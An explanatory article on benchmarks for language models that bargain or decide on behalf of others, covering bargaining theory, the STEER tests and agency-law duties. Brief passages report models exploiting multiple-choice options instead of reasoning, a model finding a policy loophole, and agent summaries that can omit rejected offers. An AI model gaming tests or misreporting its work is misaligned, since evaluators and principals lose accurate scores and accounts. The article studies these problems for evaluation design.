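# Benchmarks for language models that bargain and decide on behalf of other people

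## Bargaining, principals and benchmarks: the basic ideas

A bargaining benchmark for language models is a fixed set of negotiations with a rule for scoring how each one ends. Research groups build these tests because people have begun to let language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, haggle over prices, arrange meetings and trade goods for them, often with another model on the other side. Most of the terms used in scoring come from the economics of bargaining.

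A buyer would pay up to 100 for a second-hand bicycle, and its owner would sell it for 60 or more. These limits are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each would accept. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off. The *surplus* is the total gain from the sale, which is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or 40 here. The sale price affects how the two split the surplus but not its size. At 90, the buyer gains 10 and the seller gains 30, so their *surplus shares* are 25% and 75%.

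A share of the surplus can be calculated only when there is a deal, so it has to be reported with the *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A seller who holds out for 95 in ten such negotiations and gets it in three takes 87.5% of the surplus in each deal, but only about 26% of the surplus available across all ten. A seller who settles at 80 in nine of the ten takes 45% of that total. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) multiplied share by deal rate in this way to rank five language models that had haggled 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings.

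More deals are not always better. If the buyer's limit were 50, no price would suit both sides, and the right result would be no sale. Rowe's MIT teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation* calls this a negative bargaining range, where the parties won't settle unless at least one of them changes their limit.

### Outside options and the Nash price

A reservation price depends on what happens without a deal. The seller's 60 might be what the bicycle is worth to her if she keeps it. Keeping it is her *outside option*, which negotiation courses call her BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, corrects some common misreadings of the term. The alternative can be a negotiated deal with somebody else, or saying no and continuing to haggle with the same person. Everyone has a BATNA, however bad, because something always follows a refusal.

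The two limits only narrow the price to somewhere between 60 and 100. To pick a single price, economists usually start from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Its solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. If p is the price of the bicycle, the product is (100 − p)(p − 60), which equals 400 − (p − 80)². It is largest when p is 80, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400. At 70 or 90, the product is 300.

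Nash showed that the product rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions he thought any reasonable agreement should meet. The parties should not settle on one outcome if another would make both better off. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the agreement. Nor should the agreement depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction, since those units are arbitrary.

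When both sides value money in the same straightforward way, the rule gives an equal split. Without money, the result can be quite different. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of these gains is 60, the highest that any swap of their goods can give. The two scales have no common unit, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack.

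*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gave the figure of 80 some support by showing that parties who take turns making offers end up close to it when the pressure to settle is slight. But *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution, which is not Nash's. The choice of solution hardly matters for the bicycle, since any rule that treats the two sides alike and wastes nothing gives 80. It matters more when the sides differ. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), for instance, presents a model in which the player who is more averse to risk gets the smaller share.

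Nash also assumed that the two parties are equally skilled, whereas a benchmark is supposed to measure skill. But an uneven split can arise even between equally skilled parties, as the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues shows. When OpenAI's o3 bargained against a copy of itself, the selling copy took 67.7% of the surplus, which in the bicycle example would mean a price of about 87. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained against itself, the split was almost even. The seller named the first price in every negotiation, and o3 gained far more from that advantage than DeepSeek-V3 did. A fair test therefore has each model play both roles, as this tournament did.

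A better outside option moves the Nash price by moving the limit behind it:

| Situation | Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Surplus | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival offers | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| A dealer offers the seller 70 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 85 |
| The buyer finds the same bicycle for 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Both of these happen | 90 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| A dealer offers the seller 110 | 100 | 110 | none | no deal |

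In the second row, the dealer's offer brings the seller 5 more, but her share of the surplus is still exactly half because the surplus has shrunk. An agent that found that dealer would have helped its client but earned no credit under this measure. The uncredited value could be large. Sebenius quotes the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton, who put the value of bringing in a rival bidder early at about 50%, compared with 1 or 2% for harder haggling at the end. These figures are one practitioner's impression from company takeovers.

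Another objection to the table is theoretical. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) analyse bargaining in which equally patient parties take turns making offers and can walk out after refusing one. If offers follow each other quickly, the dealer's offer of 70 does not affect the price, because the seller already expects about 80 from the buyer and her threat to leave for 70 is not credible. Only a rival offer above 80 would raise the price, and an offer of 90 would raise it to 90. The table suits cases where a breakdown sends the seller straight to the dealer, while the turn-taking result suits cases where she can go on talking and leave when she likes.

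### What neither side knows

In practice, the buyer does not know that the seller's limit is 60, the seller does not know that the buyer's is 100, and each has a reason to lie. If they announce their limits honestly and split the difference, the price is 80. If only the seller lies, claiming that she cannot go below 75, the price rises to 87.50. If only the buyer lies, claiming a limit of 85, it falls to 72.50. But if the seller claims 90 and the buyer claims 80, no price satisfies both claims, and they lose the gain of 40 they could have shared.

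In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) describe how each party trades off the chance of a deal against its terms. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* points out that the parties would do best as a pair if both were honest, but that honesty breaks down because each earns more by shading the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the parties cannot be sure a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. A deal rate below 100% therefore does not prove that the parties bargained badly.

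The opposite error is to agree when no deal is worth having. Bergemann and colleagues tested for it by giving the seller a higher limit than the buyer in 200 of their 600 listings, so that any sale would lose money for at least one side. Buyers almost never overpaid, but sellers made the error more often. Averaged over five opponents, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 2.3% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 1.9%. Against o3 alone, the rates were 11.5% and 9.5%, so essentially all of the bad sales were to o3. The models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would do. The dependence on the opponent is more likely to last, so a bargaining score describes how a model performs against a particular set of opponents.

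### Acting for somebody else

If the buyer hands the purchase to a language model, the buyer becomes the *principal*, the person for whom somebody else acts and whose interests should count. The *agent* is the model together with its instructions and tools. The *counterparty* may be the seller herself or another model working for her.

When a model bargains for someone else, the arithmetic is the same, but the principal bears the loss from its mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues found that, as a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash captured 24.3% of the surplus on average, while o3 captured 47.2%. For the bicycle, that is the difference between paying about 90 and paying about 81. Gemini-2.5-Flash also closed fewer deals than o3, 86.4% against 98.0%.

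An agent also has to learn what its principal wants. In this tournament that was easy, because each model's instructions gave its reservation price, the formula for its gain and a ban on going past the reservation price. A real buyer may never have worked out a reservation price, and may care more about the brakes, or about collecting the bicycle on Saturday, than about getting the last 5 off the price. Human representatives also owe duties such as loyalty and confidentiality, which a price does not measure.

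"Deciding for others" can mean two different jobs. An agent can represent one person against others, as the buyer's agent does, or it can choose for a group whose members disagree. If a buyer and seller jointly ask a model to name a price, it has no more reason to favor the buyer with 61 than the seller with 99, so 80 is a sensible answer. For the buyer's agent, 61 would be an excellent result. A test that rewards low prices would therefore wrongly penalize a mediator for choosing 80.

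Nash's formula is used both to predict what rational parties will agree and to decide how an arbiter ought to rule, which adds to the confusion. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", while the 1989 survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein treats bargaining theory only as a way to predict agreements.

An agent that decides for a group needs a rule for combining its members' preferences, and better bargaining doesn't settle which rule to use. Suppose three housemates want to share a bicycle. A city bike is worth 100 to one of them and 30 to each of the others, while a folding bike is worth 50 to all three. The city bike has the higher total value, 160 to 150, but the folding bike wins a vote two to one. The theory of how to turn several people's preferences into one decision is called *social choice*, and it offers many rules that conflict in this way. An agent may also have to bargain and decide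 for a group in the same task. If it is buying for the household, it needs a reservation price, and the household has none until its members have settled on a rule.

### Why a negotiation has no answer key

Many benchmarks use a program to compare the model's output with a *reference answer*, an answer known in advance to be right, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. This method is poorly suited to agents that act over many steps. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent did, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. It generally favours grading what the agent produced over the path it took. In one of its examples, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task. This got the customer a better result, but the test as written counted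 it as a failure.

Bargaining is an extreme case of a task with no single correct answer. The buyer's agent can open at 50 and climb slowly to 80, or open at 70, hold still for several rounds and then close at 80, and neither conversation is the correct one. Whether the final price is good depends on the seller's limit. Paying 92 is a poor result if the seller would have taken 65, but a good one if the seller would have walked away below 90. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, a study of sealed offers, makes explicit that a party's best offer depends on its own limit and on what it believes about the other side's.

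In a simulation, designers can set both limits themselves, here 60 and 100, so a program can calculate the surplus share from the price alone. The program still needs the agreed price, which can be hard to identify in free conversation, where a remark like "I could see it going for 85" might be an offer or small talk. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having the models submit binding offers and acceptances through commands separate from their ordinary messages. In a market with real people, nobody knows both limits, so experimenters have to find other measures.

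Outcome scores also miss some failures. An agent that reveals its client can pay up to 100, but pays only 80 because the seller is generous, scores the same as one that kept the limit secret and paid 80, and only the transcript shows the difference. A single good result may also be luck, so Anthropic recommends running repeated trials and, where users need consistency, measuring how often an agent succeeds in all of them. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

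A benchmark's scores can be reliable without supporting the conclusions people draw from them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding test with perfectly stable rankings whose top models had seen the solutions in training, so the claim that these models can code is false. The bargaining tournament has a milder version of this problem. Its instructions included tactics written by experts, such as opening aggressively. As a seller, o3, the overall winner, opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. The ranking is good evidence of how well each model carries out a supplied strategy with a supplied limit, but much weaker evidence of how it would bargain for a buyer who had said only "get me a decent bike, not too expensive".

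## STEER: a test of economic rationality that includes decisions for others

Many of the calculations behind a good decision have a correct answer, even though a negotiation as a whole does not. If a company knows what its rival will do, one reply earns the most. If a committee has its ballots and a voting rule, one candidate wins, barring a tie. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024), short for Systematic and Tuneable Evaluation of Economic Rationality, is a benchmark of questions like these. It uses "rationality" in the usual economic sense, in which an agent assigns a number, its *utility*, to each outcome and makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

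Raman and colleagues divide decision making into 64 "elements", each a narrow skill with a definite right answer, and sort them into four settings. The first, foundations, covers arithmetic, optimisation, probability, logic and keeping track of what other people believe. For example, if Anne moves Sam's ball while he is out, he will look for it where he left it. The second, single-agent decisions, covers consistent preferences, choices under risk and the avoidance of common biases. A manager who has already spent $500,000 on a project, for instance, should not spend another $800,000 to earn $700,000. The other two settings are decisions in multi-agent environments, where the outcome also depends on what others do, and decisions on behalf of other agents.

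### Games with other players

The multi-agent setting follows the order of a game theory textbook. It begins with *normal-form games*, in which each player moves once without seeing the other's move, and a table lists the payoffs. In one example, two rival companies decide whether to spend money on holiday marketing. The first number in each cell is the payoff to "your" company:

| | Rival spends | Rival does not spend |
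|---|---|---|
| You spend | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| You do not spend | 0, 10 | 3, 3 |

If the rival has decided not to spend, spending earns you 10 and holding back earns you 3. Spending is therefore your *best response*, the move that earns you the most given the other side's move. It is also a *dominant strategy*, because it earns you more whatever the rival does. Other elements in this module require a model to read such a table, to avoid moves that are never a best response, and to eliminate bad moves for each player in turn until few are left. The last element is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of moves in which every player is making a best response to the others. In this example, the equilibrium is for both companies to spend. Unlike Nash's bargaining solution, an equilibrium does not require the players to agree.

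In *extensive-form games* the players take turns, and the standard method is *backward induction*, working from the last move to the first. Suppose Alice's opening move lets Bob either end the game or give her a final choice. If he ends it, she gets 4 and he gets 3. If he doesn't, she chooses between 6 for herself and 2 for him, or 3 for herself and 6 for him. Bob can see that Alice would take the 6 and leave him with 2, so he ends the game. A further module covers games in which players cannot see everything that has happened. In its example, adapted from a textbook classic, a tipsy resident of a space station decides whether to pick a fight with an alien, knowing only what the alien ordered for breakfast.

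In *infinitely repeated games*, players can use threats and promises to influence each other. In one of STEER's examples, two players choose High or Low in every round. Each gets 4 if both play High and 3 if both play Low, while a player who chooses Low against High gets 6 and leaves the other with 2. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts for 80% of the same payoff now. If both always play High, each gets 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + ..., which adds up to 20. A player who switches to Low gets 6 in that round, but if both then play Low forever, the later rounds add only 12, for a total of 18. The threat of punishment is therefore enough to keep both players on High, but it would not be if a payoff in the next round counted for less than two-thirds of the same payoff now.

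The last module, *Bayesian games*, covers players who are unsure what kind of opponent or object they face. For example, a seller knows whether her painting is good or bad, but the buyer knows only that the two are equally likely. A good painting is worth 1 to the seller and 5 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. If the buyer offers less than 1, the seller will accept only if the painting is bad, so the buyer would be paying for something worthless. An offer of 1 is just enough to buy either kind. The painting is then worth 2.50 to the buyer on average, so he expects to gain 1.50.

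### Choosing for a group

STEER divides decisions on behalf of others into *social choice* and *mechanism design*. In social choice, the decision-maker knows everyone's preferences and has to combine them, while in mechanism design it has to ask people for their preferences, and they may lie.

The social choice half starts with properties that a method of combining preferences might have. If everyone prefers one proposal to another, the group's ranking should agree, which economists call *Pareto efficiency*. Extra support for an option should not make it lose. The group's ranking should not be circular or simply copy one member's. This half then covers three voting rules and some procedures for dividing goods fairly.

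A question about voting has to name the rule, as a small election shows. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. *Plurality* counts first places. With three candidates, the *Borda count* gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. *Copeland's method* compares the candidates in pairs and counts each candidate's wins.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
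|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Copeland's method | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

A gets 6 Borda points from three first places. B gets 7, with 4 from two first places and 3 from three second places. B wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five voters rank A last. If C withdrew, A would win under Borda too, by 3 points to 2. STEER's voting questions always specify a rule, so they test whether a model can apply it, which is easier than deciding which rule a group should use. The questions about properties only partly address that harder problem. As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, impossibility theorems show that no method can have every desirable property.

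Some of the examples would not show whether a model had used the right rule. In the Borda count example, 413 voters rank A, B, C, 176 rank B, A, C, and 123 rank A, C, B. A wins with 1,248 points, but it also has 536 of the 712 first-place votes, so a model that counted only first places would still answer correctly.

A *mechanism* is a set of rules for collecting people's reports and acting on them. The best-known property is *incentive compatibility*, which means that no one can do better by lying. Splitting the difference between announced limits, as with the bicycle, lacks this property. So does STEER's example, an auction in which the second-highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose the item is worth 100, 80 and 50 to three bidders. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder loses. If she bids 60 instead, she wins, pays 60 and gains 40. In an ordinary *second-price auction*,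 where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, she has no reason to lie, since her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays.

Two other properties are that nobody loses by taking part and that the payments balance without an outside subsidy. Both are conditions in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The final module covers particular mechanisms: a procedure for swapping houses, and choosing the auction format that raises the most money from different kinds of bidder.

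### How the questions were made and scored

Raman and colleagues turned 49 of the 64 elements into 24,500 multiple-choice questions, 500 for each element. They wrote instructions and an example for each type of question, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, produced the variations. The questions test the same skill in several subject areas, such as finance, medicine and job offers, so that a model cannot do well by knowing only one. Two people checked 2,450 of the questions and accepted 98.5% of them.

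Two of the examples in STEER's appendix lack a single right answer, though. In the one for Copeland's method, A and B both win two of their three contests, so "which candidate wins the election?" has no single answer. The example for house swapping lists what each person wants but not who owns which house at the start. In the procedure, *top trading cycles*, each person points to the owner of the house they like best, and people who form a circle trade. If A, B and C start with houses 1, 2 and 3 in that order, B ends up with house 1, but if B and C start with each other's houses, C gets it. These examples illustrate the elements and may not be in the test itself.

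Every template has a *grade level* from 1 to 13, like a school year. Questions on Nash equilibrium are in grades 8 to 11. The researchers assigned the grades by judgement and call their choices "somewhat arbitrary". They also drew a *dependency graph*, which links each skill to the simpler skills it builds on. For instance, striking out bad moves for both players in turn depends on reading the payoff table, finding best responses and understanding what the other player knows.

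The main score is *normalised accuracy*, which corrects for lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues interpret it as the share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score that a model closes. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 70% right gains 45 of the possible 75 points and scores 0.6. A model that does no better than guessing scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero. The formula printed in the paper divides by the guessing rate instead of the gap, which would give the model in this example 1.8, although the paper puts the maximum at 1. The two versions agree when a question has two options.

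### The 2024 results

GPT-4 Turbo came first among the 14 models, with 63.6% of answers correct and a normalised accuracy of 0.33. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close behind at 61.7%, and Meta's Llama-2 70B scored 41.7%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing, which may have been partly because they failed to answer in the right format. In its next benchmark, the same group corrected for models that put probability on words outside the answer options, because this could make them look worse than random.

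On foundations, GPT-4 Turbo closed three-quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. By grades 3 and 4 it closed about half, and from grade 9 onwards it did no better than chance. On best response it scored −0.12, below chance, even though the task is to find the right part of a table and pick the larger number. On eliminating bad moves it scored 0.07.

These scores are out of date, because GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and the overall figures come from runs in which it was not asked to reason before answering. When Raman and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning, all of them improved. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one test of consistent choices under risk rose from 0.08 to 0.51. The researchers describe their results as lower bounds on what each model could do. The results are also an uncertain guide to decisions on behalf of others, because every skill the paper discusses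 by name in its results belongs to one of the other three settings.

### Why test one skill at a time?

Other researchers had tested language models on particular games or financial tasks, but Raman and colleagues wanted a method that would cover decision making more broadly. They broke it into elements partly for practical reasons. If a model fails at a complicated game, a researcher can use the dependency graph to look for the simpler skill that caused the failure. STEER also produces a "report card" that each user can tailor to the skills that matter to them, since somebody who wants help with medical decisions has little use for a model's score on auctions.

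STEER also measures how far a model's score on an advanced skill exceeds its scores on the more basic skills it builds on. This matters because a model that passes the hard test but fails the easy ones may have learned the usual wording of the hard problem, and could fail if the same problem were described in other terms.

In the 2024 results, models did better at finding a Nash equilibrium than at striking out bad moves, even though finding one is supposed to depend partly on that skill. STEER concludes that its Nash equilibrium questions included too few games that can be solved by striking out bad moves. Without a separate score for the simpler skill, the researchers would probably have overestimated what the models could do.

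Separate scores are less useful for predicting whether a model will combine the skills without being told to. A best-response question gives the payoffs and the opponent's move, and it makes fairly clear that a best response is wanted. A buyer's agent has to guess the payoffs and notice for itself that the seller's last message has changed what it should do. High scores on the elements would be reassuring, but they would not show that a model can do this. Low scores are easier to interpret, since a model that cannot find the best reply when it has all the numbers is unlikely to find it in a conversation.

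### STEER-ME and other later tests

STEER's successor, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), tests *non-strategic* economics, in which nobody is big enough to move the market. A small farm deciding between wheat and corn, for example, takes prices as given and has no opponent. The benchmark has 58 elements, including consumer demand, profit maximisation and the effects of taxes. It does not repeat STEER's questions on games and voting, so it provides no newer results on them.

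Of the 27 models, OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate on all 13 elements it was tested on. It did well even on profit maximisation, where every other model was close to guessing. The researchers spot-checked correct profit-maximisation answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every one, the model had tried each option in the formula and picked the one with the highest profit, instead of working out the best choice itself. When the researchers hid the options until the model had finished reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%; guessing would score 25%. With no options at all, none of the models tested, which did not include o1-preview, got more than 10% right.

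A follow-up, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025), showed that stronger models also use the answer options to find the answer. It compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including STEER-ME, with and without options. Nearly all the models trained to reason before answering scored above 90% with the options. Without them, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3%. Picking the option closest to a wrong calculation explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Making the wrong options harder to rule out did not reliably solve the problem. Raman and colleagues recommend that test designers separate the reasoning from the choice of an option and report a score for each.

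This criticism applies to some STEER questions more than others. A question about who wins an election already names the candidates, so hiding the options would remove little information. Options help more when the answer is a number that a model can plug into a formula. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether an auction rewards honesty, have a more ordinary weakness, which is that random guessing gets about half of them right.

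Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, came closer to STEER's multi-agent setting. They had copies of the same model play against each other in auctions, public goods games and the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek, were more inclined to cooperate than people are. Cooperating lowers a model's score in a single round, where Zhou and colleagues treat betrayal as the rational move and score a model by how often it betrays. When the game repeats forever, they score the players on their combined earnings, which rewards cooperation.

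These players respond to each other, which nothing in STEER does, but each faces a copy of itself, which is an unusual opponent. This benchmark also doesn't retest STEER's voting skills. Its group decisions concern general knowledge and mathematics, so the members may disagree about the facts but all want the correct answer, unlike the housemates choosing a bicycle, who want different things.

### What the questions leave out

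STEER's main text does not discuss bargaining, and bargaining is not one of the 61 elements defined in the appendix. The closest match is an example for *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a version of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats. In the example, two players are "bargaining" over $100. One proposes to keep $70 and give the other $30, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The second player should accept, since $30 is better than nothing. By the same reasoning, they should accept $1. The example has no counteroffers or outside options, and neither player has to find out what the other would settle for.

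More generally, no question in STEER involves a counterparty who replies. The text either fixes the other player's move or leaves the model to assume that the player is rational. In one example, two drivers are heading towards each other. Each gets 20 if both go left or both go right, and loses 20 otherwise. The question asks for a Nash equilibrium, and both-left and both-right are equally good answers. The difficulty for real drivers would be choosing the same equilibrium as each other, which the question doesn't test. Interactive benchmarks such as TERMS-Bench, which scores live bargaining against a calculated best, can test how a model responds to the other side's replies.

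STEER also uses "on behalf of other agents" more narrowly than somebody hiring a representative would. It means choosing for a group or designing the rules under which a group will choose. Two elements on auctions come closer to representation, since the model must choose the format that would raise the most money for the seller, but it only sets the terms of the sale and never deals with a bidder.

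In some of the examples, the model acts for one other person, but STEER classifies them as single-agent decisions. In one, a doctor chooses between two treatments. The first has an 80% chance of an improvement worth 56 units of utility and otherwise does nothing. The second has a 30% chance of a cure worth 124 and a 70% chance of side effects worth −18. The expected values are 44.8 and 24.6, so the doctor should choose the first. The calculation would be the same if the doctor were the patient. The question states the utility of the side effects, but a real doctor would need to ask the patient how bad they would be.

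STEER also assumes an attitude to risk on the patient's behalf. Its correct answers depend only on the average outcome, so a 50% chance of $25,000, worth $12,500 on average, beats a certain $10,000. Raman and colleagues say they chose this standard for its simplicity and that it won't suit every circumstance. An agent looking after a client's rent money should probably take the $10,000, but STEER would count that answer as wrong.

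## How acting for a principal differs from acting for oneself

Outside a test like STEER, somebody who decides for another person has to find out what that person wants, stay within the limits that person has set, and answer to them afterwards. Courts have long handled cases in which people failed to do this, and their rules make up the law of agency. The standard US summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

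These rules do not bind a language model directly. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "at present" only instruments of the people who use them, and uses agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it applies to them. Used this way, the duties help a test designer decide what to look for, but they do not settle who is liable for a model's mistakes.

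### A buyer and a buyer's agent

The most basic difference is whose gain counts. Suppose the seller of the bicycle offers to pay the person haggling with her 5 if he agrees to a price of 90. If he is buying for himself, the 5 is a discount and he pays 85, but if he is an agent and keeps the 5, his principal still pays 90. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent therefore can't take such a payment or work for the other side unless the principal consents after learning the facts that would affect the decision. An agent may act for both the buyer and the seller if it tells them both and deals fairly with each.

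Judges developed these rules for people tempted to serve themselves. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an agent with no such interests can still let its user down, for example by using the user's confidential information to write personalised advertising. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has good theories of how to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more, but has neglected loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with.

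A person buying for himself also knows what he wants better than an agent does. Under the Restatement's section on authority, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), an agent should interpret an instruction as it knows the principal intends or, if it doesn't know, as a reasonable person in its position would from the context. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), give the example of an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS costs $100 and the US Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had the authority to choose FedEx, because the boss stressed urgency and gave no other directions. A program that scored him on cost alone would penalize him for spending $75 more than the cheapest option.

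Sometimes the agent should go back to the principal for a decision or for missing information, which is known as *escalation*. A person acting for himself never has to decide whether to do this. The law sometimes requires escalation, as Kolt notes, but each question takes some of the effort that delegating was supposed to save the principal. Suppose a buyer values avoiding an interruption at 2, and his agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it has guessed the wrong frame size, a mistake that would cost him 40. The expected loss from guessing is 4, so the agent should ask. If the same doubt were about a bell worth 10, the expected loss would be 1, so the agent should guess.

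An agent also has a *mandate*, which is whatever the principal has authorised it to do, including any limits on price, terms and disclosure. A buyer can change his mind at the last minute and pay 105, but his agent can't unless its mandate allows it. The Restatement requires an agent to stay within its authority and obey lawful instructions. Open Casebook illustrates this with an assistant who is given $5 to fetch a coffee and orders a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account.

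Breaches are harder to notice when they involve terms other than the price. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which Open Casebook reproduces, a son who had signed medical papers for his mother for years also signed her nursing home admission forms, including an optional agreement to send any dispute to arbitration. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the forms needed for admission, but not the arbitration agreement. Similarly, a buyer's agent might get the bicycle for 70 by giving up all claims over faulty brakes, and a test that scored only the price would rate the deal excellent.

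Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal may be bound by a deal that the agent had no authority to make, if the principal's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had that authority. Companies have also been held responsible for wrong information from their software. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information provided by its agents.

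An agent chooses risks that somebody else bears. Suppose the seller will accept 80 now for a bicycle worth 100 to the buyer. The agent thinks that a final offer of 70 has a 75% chance of success, and that otherwise she will sell to somebody else. Accepting gives the buyer a certain gain of 20, while holding out gives him a 75% chance of gaining 30, or 22.50 on average. An agent that held out for a thousand buyers would raise their average gain but leave about 250 of them without a bicycle. Each buyer wanted only one bicycle, so the higher average does not compensate those who got none. A benchmark that reports average surplus always favours the gamble, as do STEER's questions on risk.

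Under the duty of care, an agent must show the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". The standard is higher for an agent with special skills. The law enforces this duty partly through fear, since a human agent who breaks the rules can lose their pay or owe damages. Desai and Riedl point out that software is not aware of such penalties in the way a person is, so the threat of them does not discipline it.

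An agent also has a duty of confidentiality that a person acting for himself does not. A buyer is free to tell the seller that he could go up to 100, though doing so may be foolish, but his agent holds that figure in confidence. The American Law Institute words the duty narrowly. An agent must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's, which leaves room for disclosures that help the principal. Telling the seller that the buyer needs the bicycle by Saturday might get it delivered on time, though it might also raise the price. A test of confidentiality therefore has to specify what the principal would want to keep secret, rather than treat every disclosure as a leak.

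Finally, unlike someone who buys for himself, a principal knows only what he hears or looks up about the purchase. An agent has a duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work. Kolt thinks this duty is difficult to apply to AI because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports it accurately. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They think a developer can require software to inform its principal and, unlike a human agent, leave it little room to disobey. They are right about logs, since a developer can save every message. But most users will read the model's summary, which can omit that the agent turned down an offer of 72. A tester who has both can check the summary against the log.

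### How a restricted agent can get a better price

People usually delegate to save time or use somebody else's expertise. But an agent can sometimes also get a better price because it has less freedom than its principal, as the economist Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. His best course is to make the claim true, which he could do through a binding bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A company could do the same by sending an agent who may spend up to $16,000 when the board of directors cannot meet for several months to raise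 the limit. If the seller knows this, she has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

Schelling also considered agents with incentives of their own. A driver's threat to go to court over a car accident may not be credible, but the same threat from his insurance company is more credible, because the company has to protect the reputation it will need in later claims.

Suppose the bicycle buyer, whose true limit is still 100, gives his agent a binding limit of 75 and the seller knows about it. If they split the difference between 60 and 75, the price falls from 80 to 67.50 and the buyer's gain rises from 20 to 32.50. That assumes the seller treats 75 as what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. She may instead treat it as a cap on what the agent can pay, while believing the bicycle is worth much more than that to the buyer. Nash's formula, applied to the true gains with prices above 75 ruled out,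 then gives a price of 75, because that is the available price closest to 80. The buyer's gain rises by only 5, to 25. This result is closer to Schelling's example, in which the buyer pays his announced limit.

The risk is that the limit rules out a good deal. If the seller's own limit turns out to be 78, an unrestricted agent could have split the difference at 89, gaining 11 for each side. With the limit of 75 there is no sale, and a surplus of 22 is lost. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's limit is either 60 or 78. If the restriction would lower the price to 67.50, it benefits the buyer when the chance of 60 is above about 47%. If it would lower the price only to 75, the chance has to be above about 69%. The restriction never benefits the buyer and seller together, because it either moves money from one to the other or prevents the sale. If the seller also restricts her agent, at 85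 for example, the two agents will fail to trade even though a surplus of 40 was available.

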